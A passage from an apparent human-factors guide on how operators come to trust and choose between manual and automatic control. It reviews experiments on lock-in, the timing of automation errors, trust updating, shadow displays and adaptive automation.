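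A short interview can help to tell these errors apart. The supervisor can ask which ways of doing the job are available, how often each would succeed, and what switching would involve. Suppose the automation succeeds 80% of the time and the operator 70%. An operator who says the automation succeeds 60% of the time has made an appraisal error. One who gives both figures correctly but stays in manual may be making an action error, or may be considering a drawback that the supervisor has overlooked. For example, the pilots in Kirlik's experiment would have seemed to be making action errors to someone who forgot how long the autopilot took to engage.

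The same doubt applies to misuse, because someone who keeps using automation they know is faulty may have learned to work around the fault.

An operator who is locked into one mode has usually misjudged manual or automatic control, and staying in that mode keeps them from seeing the evidence that would correct the mistake. The experiments on disuse do not show how common this is, because a diagnostic aid can keep giving advice to people who ignore it, so they can still see evidence that they misjudged it.

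### Six reasons to stay

Once a supervisor has established that the other mode is better, there are still several reasons an operator might not use it, and they call for different remedies.

| Reason for staying | What should lead the operator to switch |
|---|---|
| Cost of switching | Quicker engagement, or more tasks still to come |
| Workload | A change in how much else they have to do |
| Stable preference | Little except an instruction or a new incentive |
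| High switching threshold | A larger difference between the modes |
| Slow updating | More of the evidence they already receive |
| Missing evidence | Credible evidence about the unused mode |

Only the last row describes lock-in. More than one row can apply to the same operator. For example, an operator with a high threshold who has never seen the controller work may need to learn that it is better and that the difference is large.

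An operator who consistently prefers manual control isn't necessarily prejudiced. They may enjoy the work, be the one who will take the blame for a failure, or want to keep in practice. The plant's managers might also want operators to keep in practice, since manual skill fades, but a comparison of this month's output won't show that benefit.

People also start with different expectations. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, participants who were generally more inclined to trust automation expected the AI to be more accurate before they had seen it work, as did those who knew more about AI. An operator may therefore already have a firm opinion of a controller they have never used.

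An operator's low opinion of a controller can come from a different task. The participants used the same AI for three kinds of task, and its accuracy differed between them. Participants whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher, on average. A supervisor should ask operators where their low opinion of a controller comes from, because it may be a fair judgement of another function on the same screen.

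### Why a log of choices can't prove lock-in

Operators' logs can show a tendency to repeat the last choice even when that choice has no effect on the next one, because some people consistently choose automatic more often than others. Suppose that none of 100 operators is affected by their previous choice, but half choose automatic on 90% of trials and the other half choose it on 10%. When their records are pooled, 82% of automatic trials are followed by another automatic trial, while only 18% of manual trials are followed by an automatic one.

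Looking at one operator at a time removes the illusion. An operator from the first half chooses automatic 90% of the time, whether the previous trial was automatic or manual. This comparison can't be made for an operator who has never switched modes, who is usually the person the supervisor is worried about.

An operator may also repeat the same choice because of the conditions. If a faulty sensor makes the controller unreliable for a week, every sensible operator will use manual control that week. Adding the fault log to the analysis helps distinguish these runs from those of a stuck operator, if the log includes faults that operators noticed but maintenance staff missed.

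Grouping operators by how they use automation can reveal patterns that an average hides, but it doesn't explain them. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students do 100 ten-second trials. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while reporting any human figure in a set of photographs. They could see only one task's display at a time. An automated aid announced "danger" or "safe", and the students could act on the announcement at once or check the photographs first. The aid was right in 70% of its "danger" announcements and 84% of its "safe" ones.

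| Number of students, out of 41 | First 25 trials | Last 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on more than 90% of alarms without checking | 4 | 16 |
| Acted on fewer than 10% of alarms without checking | 19 | 15 |
| Accepted more than 90% of "safe" judgements without checking | 8 | 20 |
| Accepted fewer than 10% of "safe" judgements without checking | 9 | 6 |

By the end, the students acted on an average of 54% of alarms without checking, but 31 of the 41 were at one extreme or the other. A researcher who saw only the last 25 trials might think early experience had locked two groups into opposite habits.

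The set-up makes that explanation unlikely, because the students had plenty of evidence about the aid. They received its judgement on every trial, whether or not they acted on it, and saw their score straight afterwards. Those who checked the photographs could also see directly whether the aid had been right.

It isn't clear that either group was wrong about the alarms. Schuler and Yang cite an estimate by Wickens and Dixon that automation may not be worth using if it is right less than 70% of the time, and these alarms were right exactly that often. More students came to accept the "safe" judgements, which were more accurate. Schuler and Yang call the lowest level of unchecked use "extreme disuse", but that label may be too strong, because a student who looked at the photographs after every alarm may still have been using the alarm as a reason to look.

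### Why unchanged ratings don't prove fixed beliefs

Asking operators what they believe may not reliably identify those who have stopped learning, though it seems more direct. In the same experiment, 67.3% of ratings did not change after feedback, and Biswas and colleagues found that about another 9% changed by less than five points on the 100-point scale. A supervisor with similar records might conclude that most operators had made up their minds.

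Someone's rating may stay the same even though they have sensibly changed their mind, because a person with a lot of experience should change their estimate only slightly after one more result. Suppose two people both think that an AI is right 70% of the time, but one person's opinion carries as much weight as ten past results and the other's as much as a hundred. After a single failure, Bayes' rule lowers the first person's estimate to 63.6% and the second's to 69.3%. The second person may well leave the slider at 70, even though they have learned exactly as much as they should.

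People whose ratings stayed flat in one task were more likely to give flat ratings in another, but many did so in only one of the three tasks, so flatness was not a fixed trait. Ratings were slightly more likely to change in the first three trials of a task (36 or 37% of trials) than later (about 29 to 33%). People may have become more certain, or tired of the question.

Biswas and colleagues did find signs that unchanged ratings mattered. Some participants never changed a rating during any of the three tasks. Their estimates started about 30 points away from the AI's real accuracy, much like everyone else's. By the end of a task, the other participants had reduced their average error to 21 points, while theirs was still about 30. The results they saw were no less surprising, so a lack of reasons to update can't explain the difference. They either did not learn or did not report what they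 had learned, and the ratings alone can't show which.

The experiment can't show whether choosing one mode stops people learning about the other, because participants found out whether the AI was right on every trial, even when they rejected its answer. As one would expect with this feedback, ratings changed about as often when people had rejected the AI's answer (33% of trials) as when they had accepted it (30%). If the experimenters had hidden the result whenever someone rejected the answer, and ratings had then changed much less often on those trials, that would have been good evidence that disuse stops people learning.

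An operator's choices can help to interpret their ratings. The original analysis found that participants' use of the AI depended mainly on how accurate they thought it was. If an operator's use of a controller changes while their rating stays at 60, the rating scale is probably too coarse or the operator has stopped taking the ratings seriously. If use and rating both stay the same after a long series of good results, it is more plausible that the operator isn't learning.

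### Tests that can separate the explanations

Neither choices nor ratings are enough by themselves, so a supervisor or researcher has to run an experiment. One approach is to train all operators equally in both modes, then randomly assign half to start work in automatic and half in manual. After a set period, all of them can choose freely. Random assignment should balance out lasting differences between people, so if the groups still choose differently months later, the starting mode must have affected their choices.

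This test needs more people than most control rooms have. Suppose that 80% of the operators who started in automatic are using it a month later, compared with 50% of those who started in manual. With 20 operators in each group, that difference of 30 percentage points is only about twice its standard error, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. Even a reliable difference would not explain why the starting mode mattered, because habit, the effort of switching and a lack of evidence about the other mode could all keep people where they began. To test whether lack of evidence is the cause, the researchers would also need to let a random half of each group see how the unused mode was performing. If it is, the starting mode should matter much less for the operators who can see how both modes perform.

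Another test is to make the automation gradually more reliable, then gradually less so, and record when the operator changes mode in each direction. Suppose an operator has a manual capability of 0.6 and a switching threshold of 0.15, and can see the controller throughout. If the changes are slow and there is no noise, Gao and Lee's model predicts that the operator will switch to automatic when the controller's capability rises above 0.75 and back to manual when it falls below 0.45.

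The gap between those two points can come from the threshold or from slow updating. If the sequence is run more slowly, a gap caused by slow updating shrinks because the operator has more time to catch up, while a gap caused by the threshold stays at 0.30 however slowly the controller changes.

An operator in manual who can't see how the controller is performing won't notice that it has improved, so they will switch to automatic only by chance as its reliability rises. But an operator already in automatic can see it getting worse and will switch to manual. The test should be done in a simulator, because nobody should make a working plant less reliable to study its operators. It also takes time, and people who work out that the reliability is rising and falling may start to anticipate the changes.

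The most direct test is to show operators what the unused mode would have achieved on the tasks they have just done. If an operator who has been in manual for months switches soon after seeing the controller's results, they had probably stayed in manual because they lacked that evidence. The comparison is easy to produce for a diagnostic aid, because the experimenter can record the aid's answers while the operator works without it. It is harder for a pump controller, because the plant would have responded differently under automatic control. Someone has to simulate that response, and the operator may have good reason to doubt the simulation.

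A display like this might also persuade people just by drawing attention to the automation. Including jobs in which manual control is better would test for this. Operators should switch to automation after seeing it produce good results and stay with manual control after seeing it produce poor ones. If they switch in both cases, they are responding to the attention the display draws to the automation rather than to the results, and the test has not identified anyone who was locked in.

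Operators who stay in manual after seeing good results from automatic control may doubt the results, have a high threshold for switching, or need more evidence to change their minds. If an operator accepts the figures and agrees that the controller would do better, the supervisor should time how long it takes to engage the controller before calling the choice a mistake.

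## Planning an operator's first period of use

It is hard to prove that an operator is stuck in the wrong mode, so it is worth planning the first hours of use to make getting stuck less likely. The planner must decide which mode the operator starts in, how reliable the automation must be before release, and whether operators should see it fail early. Most of the relevant experiments vary the order in which people experience good and bad performance.

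The order of the automation's successes and failures can matter even when people see all of them, because people may give extra weight to the earliest or latest ones. Order can also matter because a bad start makes people stop using the automation and miss its later successes, which is called lock-in. Knowing whether participants could judge the automation while they were not relying on it helps distinguish these explanations.

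### Automation that starts badly

In Fox and Boehm-Davis's 1998 experiment, drivers kept distrusting a navigation aid that had started out unreliable. Fox (1996), in *The Effects of Information Accuracy on User Trust and Compliance*, set out the plan for the study. Each driver would come to 40 forks in a simulated road, ten in each of four trials. At each fork, one branch would be congested and the other clear, and the aid would suggest which to take. For one group, the advice would be right 40% of the time in the first trial, then 60, 80 and 100%. A second group would have the reverse order, and a third would have 60, 40, 100 and 80%. Every driver would get good advice at 28 of the 40 forks, so the groups would differ only in the order of the accuracy levels.

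Since one branch was always congested, a driver who ignored the advice would still find out whether it had been right. If the experiment followed this plan, lock-in can't explain the lasting distrust. The drivers may have been slow to change their minds, since those who started at 40% would have received perfect advice only at the last ten forks.

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, gave people much longer to change their minds. Their 98 participants saw 300 images of blue and orange squares, each for 1.2 seconds, and said which colour covered more of the image. The split was 51 to 49. An automated aid gave its answer first. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for 53 participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other 45. Participants rated their trust after every ten images.

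Trust fell in both groups. It started high and declined after a delay in the group whose aid got worse. In the group whose aid got better, trust declined steadily and didn't recover even in the last block, when all of the aid's answers were right.

Participants saw the aid's answer every time but were never told which answers were correct, so they could judge the aid only by comparing its answers with their own. Suppose someone picks the right colour 75% of the time without help, and their mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. They will agree with the aid on 50% of images if it is right half the time, and on 75% if it is always right. A perfect aid will therefore seem to them to be wrong on a quarter of the images. For someone who is right only 60% of the time, agreement rises from 50% to 60%, which is easy to miss. This may be why the aid's reliability affected trust more among people who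 were confident in their own ability, if the confident people were also the better judges.

The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, which ran the study, suggests that people learned to disregard the aid and then stopped checking it, so they did not know it was improving. That would be a kind of lock-in caused by inattention and lack of feedback. However, participants' accuracy rose as the aid improved, even while they rated it lower, so some of them must still have been following it at least occasionally.

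In a second experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was 70% reliable. Its reliability rose to 80%, 90% and then 100%, where it stayed for the last three blocks. The participants' trust rose for four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that automation should be about 70% reliable when people start using it, though they say the figure may depend on the application.

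The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than it looks. The researchers recruited the group whose aid started at 70% accuracy separately instead of assigning people to it at random. That aid was also right 90% of the time over the whole session, against 75% for the aid that started at 50%, and it was perfect for half the session instead of a sixth. The later blocks could therefore account for part of the difference between the groups. In the first block, people trusted the 70% aid less than the other group trusted the 50% aid.

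An aid that is right half the time on a two-way choice is also no better than a coin toss. The result is a good reason not to release useless automation and fix it later, but it doesn't show at what accuracy between 50% and 70% the danger ends. In a task with six possible answers, an aid that is right half the time could be quite helpful.

### Errors early or late in a session

In these experiments, reliability changed in steps. In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Julian Sanchez (2006) varied when an alarm's errors occurred within an hour but kept their number the same. Sixty younger and 60 older adults operated a simulated farm vehicle, keeping a drifting square in place by hand while the alarm warned them of deer ahead. They could check for deer themselves by holding down the spacebar, but couldn't control the square while they did so.

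The alarm system was right in 95.4% of the 240 fifteen-second periods. It made ten errors of one kind, either false alarms or misses, and then one of the opposite kind. The errors came throughout the hour for a third of participants, in the first half for another third, and in the second half for the rest. At the end, the second-half group trusted the system less than either of the other groups did. Among the younger adults, late errors lowered trust but did not change their estimates of how often the system had been right.

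Lock-in can't explain this result either. Participants who relied on the system saw a collision message when it misled them, and those who checked for deer could see directly whether an alarm was true. The people with early errors then saw half an hour of faultless performance, which gave them a chance to regain their trust. Sanchez attributes the difference to how recent the errors were, but adds that half an hour without errors may also have raised people's expectations and made later errors more disappointing.

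Whether early or late errors seem more harmful can depend on when researchers ask about trust. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, point out that a study that found late failures more damaging used a questionnaire after the session, while one that found early failures more damaging added up ratings taken during it. In an invented example, a person gives ten trust ratings, starting at 80. A failure lowers the rating to 50, and it then rises by six points each time until it is back at 80.

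| When the failure happens | Last rating | Average of all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the second rating | 80 | 71.0 |
| Just before the ninth rating | 56 | 74.6 |

The failure does the same harm in both rows, but the late failure looks worse if you compare last ratings, and the early one looks worse if you compare averages.

Ebinger and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing trust just before and just after the failure. Forty people rode in a simulated car that drove itself while they watched videos. On the third of three 15-minute drives, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Trust dropped by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant. After the early failures, trust recovered fully during the rest of the drive.

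With 20 drivers in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Its figures are compatible with a drop up to about 12 percentage points larger after early failures than after late ones, or up to about 19 points larger after late failures. The drivers had also spent half an hour with automated driving before even the early failure, including a drive in heavy rain with small swerves. Ebinger and colleagues told them that each drive used a different version of the system, but that failure was still hardly part of their first experience. The study is therefore better evidence about failures in established use than about failures on the first day.

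*When Algorithms Err* (2023) examines the beginning of use more directly, with two experiments that compared a large error when people first started using a predictive algorithm with one after long use. The early error reduced reliance substantially and persistently, while the late one had a smaller, temporary effect. The difference disappeared when users had more control over how to use the predictions. People can usually compare a prediction with the outcome even if they didn't follow it, so a lack of evidence about the algorithm's accuracy is probably not the main reason the early error had a lasting effect.

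The Kelley School of Business, where two of the study's researchers work, concludes that releasing an incomplete AI product and fixing it later may be a poor strategy. If early errors are unavoidable, the finding about control suggests that operators could start by adjusting the automation's output instead of having to accept or reject it whole.

### What one success or failure does to trust

To estimate how much an early failure will lower an operator's trust, a planner needs trust ratings taken after every event. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports such ratings from 75 people who tried to recognize pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, they chose between two pictures, saw which one an automated aid recommended, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90% of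 the time, depending on the group.

| First choice | Aid | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

There were only two pictures to choose from, so anyone who learned whether their final choice was correct also knew whether the aid had been right. The table therefore shows how people respond to evidence about automation, whether or not they follow the aid.

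Trust fell two to four times as much after a failure as it rose after a success. A person who gets the answer right alone gains 1.2 points of trust when the aid gives the same answer, and loses 3.7 when the aid is wrong and they overrule it. At those rates, trust holds steady only if the aid is right about 76% of the time. For someone whose first answer is repeatedly wrong and who then follows the aid, the break-even point is about 69%. These are rough estimates from group averages, and the changes must get smaller as trust nears either end of the scale. But they suggest that skilled operators need better automation than beginners before their trust grows. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 with the 70% aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid.

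People lost less trust in an automated aid when they caught its mistake than when it led them to a wrong answer, although the aid was equally wrong in both cases. A planner can therefore reduce the loss of trust by arranging for early failures to happen where operators can catch them. The aid's successes raised trust more when people had got the answer wrong themselves, so automation makes a better impression on hard tasks than on easy ones. The reverse also seems to hold. *Learning From the Slips of Others* explains that automation errors stand out more on tasks operators can easily do themselves. However, choosing tasks only to raise trust could lead operators to trust the automation too much in ordinary work.

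### How people learn how reliable automation is

Trust changes partly because people revise their estimate of how often the automation is right. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) compared eight models of that process, using data from 240 people in eight conditions. Participants sorted ships into six types with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, they learned whether the adviser had been right, even if they had rejected its advice, and then estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The adviser's reliability could change without warning. In one experiment, it was 90% for some people and 60% for others over the first 40 ships, then 75% for everyone over the next 80.

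The model that did best in seven of the eight conditions uses the same kind of rule as Gao and Lee's. Each success moves the person's estimate a fixed share of the way towards 100%, and each failure moves it the same share of the way towards 0%. The difference is that the person keeps two estimates, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. They normally use the slow estimate, but switch to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, which is a sign that something has changed.

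In the group that started at 90%, the averages were 78% for the starting estimate, 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 31 percentage points for the threshold. A person with these values would respond as follows.

| Event | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Estimate the person uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Failure | 76% | 51% | 76% |
| Failure | 73% | 33% | 33% |
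| Success | 74% | 56% | 74% |

Two failures in a row cut the person's estimate by more than half, and one success almost restores it. An operator who learned like this would quickly return to repaired automation if they could see it working. If they had switched to manual after the second failure and couldn't see the success, their estimate would stay at 33%.

First impressions also fade under this rule if the operator keeps seeing results. At a slow rate of 0.03, the starting estimate keeps half its weight after 23 results but only 5% after 100. Distrust that lasts through thousands of visible results needs another explanation, such as inattention.

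A good first week doesn't guarantee that an operator will keep using reliable automation. Automation that is right 95% of the time fails twice in a row about once in 420 tasks on average, and even an experienced operator could abandon it then. Long experience would protect operators against overreacting to such a run of bad luck if they gave every past result equal weight, but a model that does this was the best description of no more than 9% of the people Strickland and colleagues could classify in any condition. The two-speed rule gives much less protection. However, no participant classified more than 160 ships, and Strickland and colleagues suggest that experts may revise their estimates only when there is evidence of a serious problem.

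People also differed a great deal. In one condition, the adviser's reliability dropped from 90% to 70% for 40 ships and then returned to 90%. A model with no learning best described 47% of the people the researchers could classify in that condition. Some of them may not have bothered to report what they noticed, but a planner shouldn't assume that every operator will detect a modest decline, even when the screen shows the result of every task.

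### Expecting perfection

Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that people may reject automation after its first error because they expect it to be nearly perfect, so its errors stand out and get too much attention. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* reports that when expectations are high, trust falls more steeply after an automation failure than after a human error. If this explanation is right, warning operators that the automation will sometimes fail should make them less likely to reject it after the first failure.

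Sanchez's participants had such a warning. The instructions described the alarm system as very reliable but not perfect, and in training it made eight correct detections, one miss and one false alarm. Sanchez counted how many people checked for deer just before and just after each error in the main session. Most errors caused no sharp change, but noticeably more people started to check after the first error that followed half an hour of faultless performance. The long run without errors had apparently raised their expectations despite the warning, although each group had only ten people.

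Other operators have kept using automation after it failed. Sanchez cites a 1996 finding by Riley that people did not use automation less after each failure. Operators returned promptly to automation in the two studies that Gao and Lee contrast with Lee and Moray's. In Ebinger and colleagues' simulator, drivers watched the road more during the failures but soon went back to their videos.

These results are good evidence that one error doesn't usually end an operator's use of automation, but much weaker evidence against lock-in. The drivers in the simulator could take over, but whenever they let the car drive again, they saw how well it was doing. None of the experiments on the order of errors forced participants to choose between using an aid and knowing how well it performed.

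In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust in a robot fell after a period without errors and rose after its failures, the opposite of the usual pattern. Growing familiarity with the robot might explain the rise, but not the earlier fall. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, concludes that research on the timing of errors is limited and that the effects of timing depend heavily on the stakes, the severity of the error and what users expect. A planner should therefore test any rule about timing on their own operators.

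### Choosing the starting mode

Experienced manual operators who are getting a new controller should start in automatic, because they already know how well they perform by hand and need evidence about the controller. Newcomers should start in manual, which builds the skill they will need if the controller fails and gives them some basis for judging it later.

In either case, operators should use the less familiar mode for a fixed number of tasks before they choose freely. In the earlier example, where automation succeeds 80% of the time and manual control 70%, an operator who could switch at any time had a 55% chance of permanently abandoning automation, the better mode. If operators must first use the automation for ten tasks, they have only a 12% chance of preferring manual control at that point, and just under a one-in-three chance of ever giving up the automation.

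Operators lose little from the requirement if the automation turns out to be worse. If it succeeded 60% of the time, they would have on average one fewer success in ten tasks than with manual control. Where a single failure could injure someone or wreck equipment, operators should do the ten tasks in a simulator.

A fixed number also prevents operators from stopping just after a failure, when their estimate is at its lowest. But they also need to see the correct result of each task. Rittenberg and colleagues' participants spent 300 trials with their aid and still didn't recognize that it had improved.

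### Deciding when the automation is good enough

The success rate operators achieve by hand is a better standard for a controller than a fixed threshold of 70%. An operator who succeeds 95% of the time will be right to switch off a controller that succeeds 80% of the time. If the controller does well only in some conditions, the planner can release it for those conditions first. Operators then start with a reliable controller and don't learn to distrust it during start-ups or faults that it can't yet handle.

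Automation that learns from use may be worth releasing earlier, because delay deprives it of the cases it needs to improve. Alternatively, it can run in the background, recording what it would have done while operators work by hand. This works better for an aid that gives advice than for a controller that acts on the process.

### Whether to show failures early

A faultless start is attractive because a failure lowers trust much more than a success raises it, but it may lead operators to stop checking. When Rittenberg and colleagues' aid began at 100% and got worse, participants' accuracy also fell, although the images were no harder to judge. Tiredness may have contributed, but accuracy rose over the same number of images in the group whose aid improved. Participants probably kept following the aid when it was no longer reliable enough to follow.

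Seeing one kind of failure doesn't prepare operators for another. In Sanchez's experiments, people who had experienced only false alarms during the session learned to check when the alarm sounded and relax when it was silent, while those who had experienced only misses learned the reverse. When a single error of the opposite kind then occurred, 123 of 140 people, including 20 farmers from a separate experiment, failed to catch it. They caught 54% of the other errors. All of them had seen one example of each kind in training, so a single demonstration wasn't enough to prepare them.

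Training should include every important kind of failure, in a setting where operators can catch the failure and it causes no harm. Operators should then see the automation working normally again, so that the failure is not their most recent experience when they choose between manual and automatic control.

Spreading practice failures over the first weeks may be better than putting them all on the first day. Sanchez's participants checked more when errors came throughout the hour than when the same number came in the first half. But people who had to keep checking for missed deer did worse at controlling the square, so an operator with several tasks may need fewer practice failures than one whose only job is to watch the controller.

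## Reopening a settled choice

Even after a careful first week, a fault six months later can make an operator switch to manual control. If they stay in manual after the repair, someone has to give them evidence about the controller or get them to use it again. The easiest remedy is to tell them about the repair, and the most intrusive is to let the system change the mode itself.

### Telling the operator

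A repair notice can change an operator's belief about a controller they aren't using. In the earlier example, an operator who succeeds 70% of the time by hand saw the automation fail once, and their estimate of it fell to 60%, with counts of 3 and 2. If the notice convinces them that the failure came from a part the technician has replaced, they stop counting that failure, their estimate returns to 75%, and automatic looks better than manual again.

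An operator who reads only "controller repaired" in a notice has to guess whether the repair fixed the problem they saw. The notice should include the fault, what the technician changed and any test results.

A colleague's results add to an operator's own results without cancelling them. Suppose a colleague reports that the controller succeeded on eight of its last ten tasks. An operator who gives these results the same weight as their own now counts 11 successes and 4 failures, estimates a 73% success rate, and will try the controller. One who gives them half weight counts 7 successes and 3 failures, or exactly 70%, which ties with manual. An operator who gives them even less weight, perhaps because the colleague works a quieter shift, stays in manual.

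Bliss, Dunn and Fuller found in 1995 that hearsay about an alarm system was enough to change how people responded to its alarms. Hearsay can raise trust whether or not it is true, so a notice that a fault has been repaired makes operators' trust more accurate only if the repair worked. If the notice goes out before the fault is fixed, operators will return to the same fault and have good reason to ignore the next notice.

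The effect of a notice may also fade. In Gao and Lee's model, belief about an unseen mode drifts back towards the operator's first impression, so the best time for a notice is just before a shift on which the operator could try the controller. To check whether the notice worked, the supervisor can ask the operator to estimate the controller's success rate before the notice and again a few days later. If the estimate hasn't changed, the operator didn't believe the notice or didn't read it. If it has risen well above the operator's own success rate but they still use manual control, they have some other reason for doing so.

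### Showing what the idle controller would have done

A shadow display shows an operator in manual control what the automatic controller would be doing. Operators would otherwise get this evidence only in automatic control, but it can be badly misleading when their actions change the plant.

In the milk plant, the automatic pump matches its rate to the flow of incoming milk. If the flow rises from 10 to 12 litres a minute and the operator notices five minutes later, the vat is by then 10 litres too full. The operator runs the pump at 14 litres a minute for five minutes to bring it down. During this time, the shadow display shows that the controller would run the pump at 12. Under automatic control the vat would never have become overfull, but because it now is, the controller's rate seems too low.

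Many industrial controllers also correct for a running total of past errors. Suppose such a controller raises the pump rate by 1 litre a minute for every 50 litre-minutes that the vat spends above its target. If an operator is content to hold the vat 5 litres high, after 100 minutes the display will show the idle controller's pump rate as 10 litres a minute more than the vat needs. Engineers often prevent this by making the idle controller copy the operator's setting, so that the pump doesn't jump when someone engages the controller. The display then shows perfect agreement between the operator and the controller, but that isn't evidence about the controller either.

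A fairer comparison simulates the whole period with the controller running from the start. The simulation needs the incoming flow, which the operator doesn't affect, and a model of everything the operator does affect. In the milk plant that includes the steam, because milk that is too cool returns to the vat and changes the vat's level. Running the simulation with the operator's own pump settings is one way to check it. If it can't reproduce the real vat levels, its results for the controller aren't worth showing.

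An extra display also takes up attention. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 Army aviators run four simulated cockpit tasks at once, with automation that could take over any of them. In half the sessions, a panel showed what the automation was doing and why. With the panel, the aviators were less efficient at handling several tasks together, responded worse to warning lights, and did worse on questions about what was happening and what would happen next. The panel explained automation in use, but a shadow display would take up attention in the same way, so it may be better to show the comparison after the shift.

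If the display has misled the operator, the results will show it once the operator engages the controller. A supervisor who has logged the simulation's predictions can compare them with the controller's actual performance.

### Low-stakes trials

A trial gives operators first-hand results, so they don't have to trust a colleague or a simulation. The supervisor picks work where a failure would do little harm. The operator runs it in the mode they don't normally use and can take back control if something goes badly wrong.

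In *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 pilots of highly automated aircraft at one airline, and 85.3% said they flew by hand as much as possible, weather and tiredness permitting. Only 6.2% said they turned the automation on as soon as they could after takeoff. Many also said they chose simpler autopilot modes to keep themselves involved. These answers are self-reported, and one respondent who checks other pilots' flying complained that most did not back up the automation with raw data.

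The pilots' preference for good weather also limits what they learn about their own skill. An operator's trial of a repaired controller can have the same problem. Suppose the controller succeeds on 98% of tasks in quiet periods whether or not the repair worked, but in busy periods it succeeds on 85% if the repair worked and 50% if it didn't. Ten successful tasks in a quiet period would then give no evidence about the repair, and an operator would be right to object that the tasks were too easy. The supervisor can replay recorded busy periods in a simulator, or move the trial to harder work in stages.

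Some of Bhana's pilots did the reverse and disconnected the automation when programming it became too much, which gives an equally one-sided impression of manual control.

### Scheduled periods in the other mode

Under a schedule, operators collect new evidence whether or not they want to. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports the best-known test. In three 30-minute sessions, participants did tracking and fuel management by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any malfunction that the automation missed. One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, and another did so only if they had been monitoring poorly. The control groups left the gauges to the automation throughout.

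All the groups missed most of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. After ten minutes of manual control, both groups that could get the gauges back caught significantly more failures than before, even though the automation was running the gauges again. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) includes an earlier report of the same design with 18 people who were not pilots. They detected about 35% of failures before the manual period and an average of about 62% after it. Experienced pilots also improved, from a higher starting point.

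The two methods of deciding who took over had similar effects, perhaps because they rarely differed in practice. In a related experiment in Morrison's collection, people returned to manual control if they had caught fewer than 57% of the failures. If the cut-off was similar here, most people would have fallen below it.

The benefit of the manual period faded over the following blocks. This suggests that the period renewed people's attention more than it taught them to recognize malfunctions, since that skill should last longer than half an hour. In another experiment, people took over the gauges twice, half an hour apart, and their detection of malfunctions stayed better overall. Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that better monitoring requires more frequent manual periods.

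These experiments studied complacency. They don't show that a scheduled period changes which mode operators choose, because the participants couldn't choose their mode. An operator stuck in manual needs a period in automatic instead. This would give them the evidence they lack, but they might still return to manual as soon as it ended.

If that happens every time, the supervisor should check the operator's estimates. If the estimate of the controller hasn't changed despite good results, the operator may not have been watching, or may think the scheduled periods were too easy. If the estimate has risen, more periods in automatic will probably add little. The comparison should leave out the first few minutes after each change, because the operator may still be getting used to the process.

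Scheduled manual periods also slow the loss of manual skill, so they may be useful even for operators who have chosen the right mode.

### Switching started by the system

Adaptive automation shifts a task between the operator and the machine in response to events, the operator's performance or an estimate of their workload. In *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson combined studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. It can also break lock-in, because the operator sees the other mode at work even if they would not have chosen it.

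Frequent changes can cancel the benefit. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, people could hand a tracking task to the automation for two minutes at a time. In other sessions the computer handed over the task at the times another participant had chosen, so both kinds of session had the same number of changes. Preliminary results showed that performance fell slightly in both, but less when people chose for themselves.

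Performance was also worse with more changes of control, although people who were struggling may have asked for help more often. That explanation doesn't apply to a study by Scallen, Hancock and Duley, in which control changed hands at fixed intervals of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Inagaki (2003) reports in *Adaptive Automation* that very short cycles disrupted performance in that study too.

Forcing people to use automation also increases their reliance on it without necessarily changing their opinion of it. In half of Vogl and colleagues' sessions, the automation took over tasks by itself, and in the other half it suggested a change and the aviator decided. The aviators understood the situation better when they decided. When the automation took over, they spent more of their time looking at the fuel task it was running. Their trust ratings and their use of the automation did not differ reliably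 between the two kinds of session.

Vogl and colleagues interpret the extra looking as a lack of trust. But when an operator has avoided a controller for months, the supervisor wants them to look at it closely. It would be a bad sign if the operator were still watching it closely after weeks of good results.

#### Who should decide when time is short

People are sometimes bad at turning on automation when they need it. Inagaki cites an experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur in which tired participants were less likely to engage automation even when they were supposed to. An overloaded operator may also have no time to set the automation up.

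Whether the system should act without asking depends on how much harm a delay does. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of a plant's alarms are real and that an unnecessary shutdown does 20 units of harm. Automation that shuts the plant down at every alarm does an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2 units of harm per alarm. An operator who checks first always decides correctly but takes 30 seconds. If each second of delay in a real emergency does 0.05 units of harm, checking first does an average of 0.9 × 30 × 0.05 = 1.35 units per alarm, and the operator should keep the decision. At 0.1 units a second, the average is 2.7 units, and the automation should act. The two options do equal harm at about 0.074 units a second.

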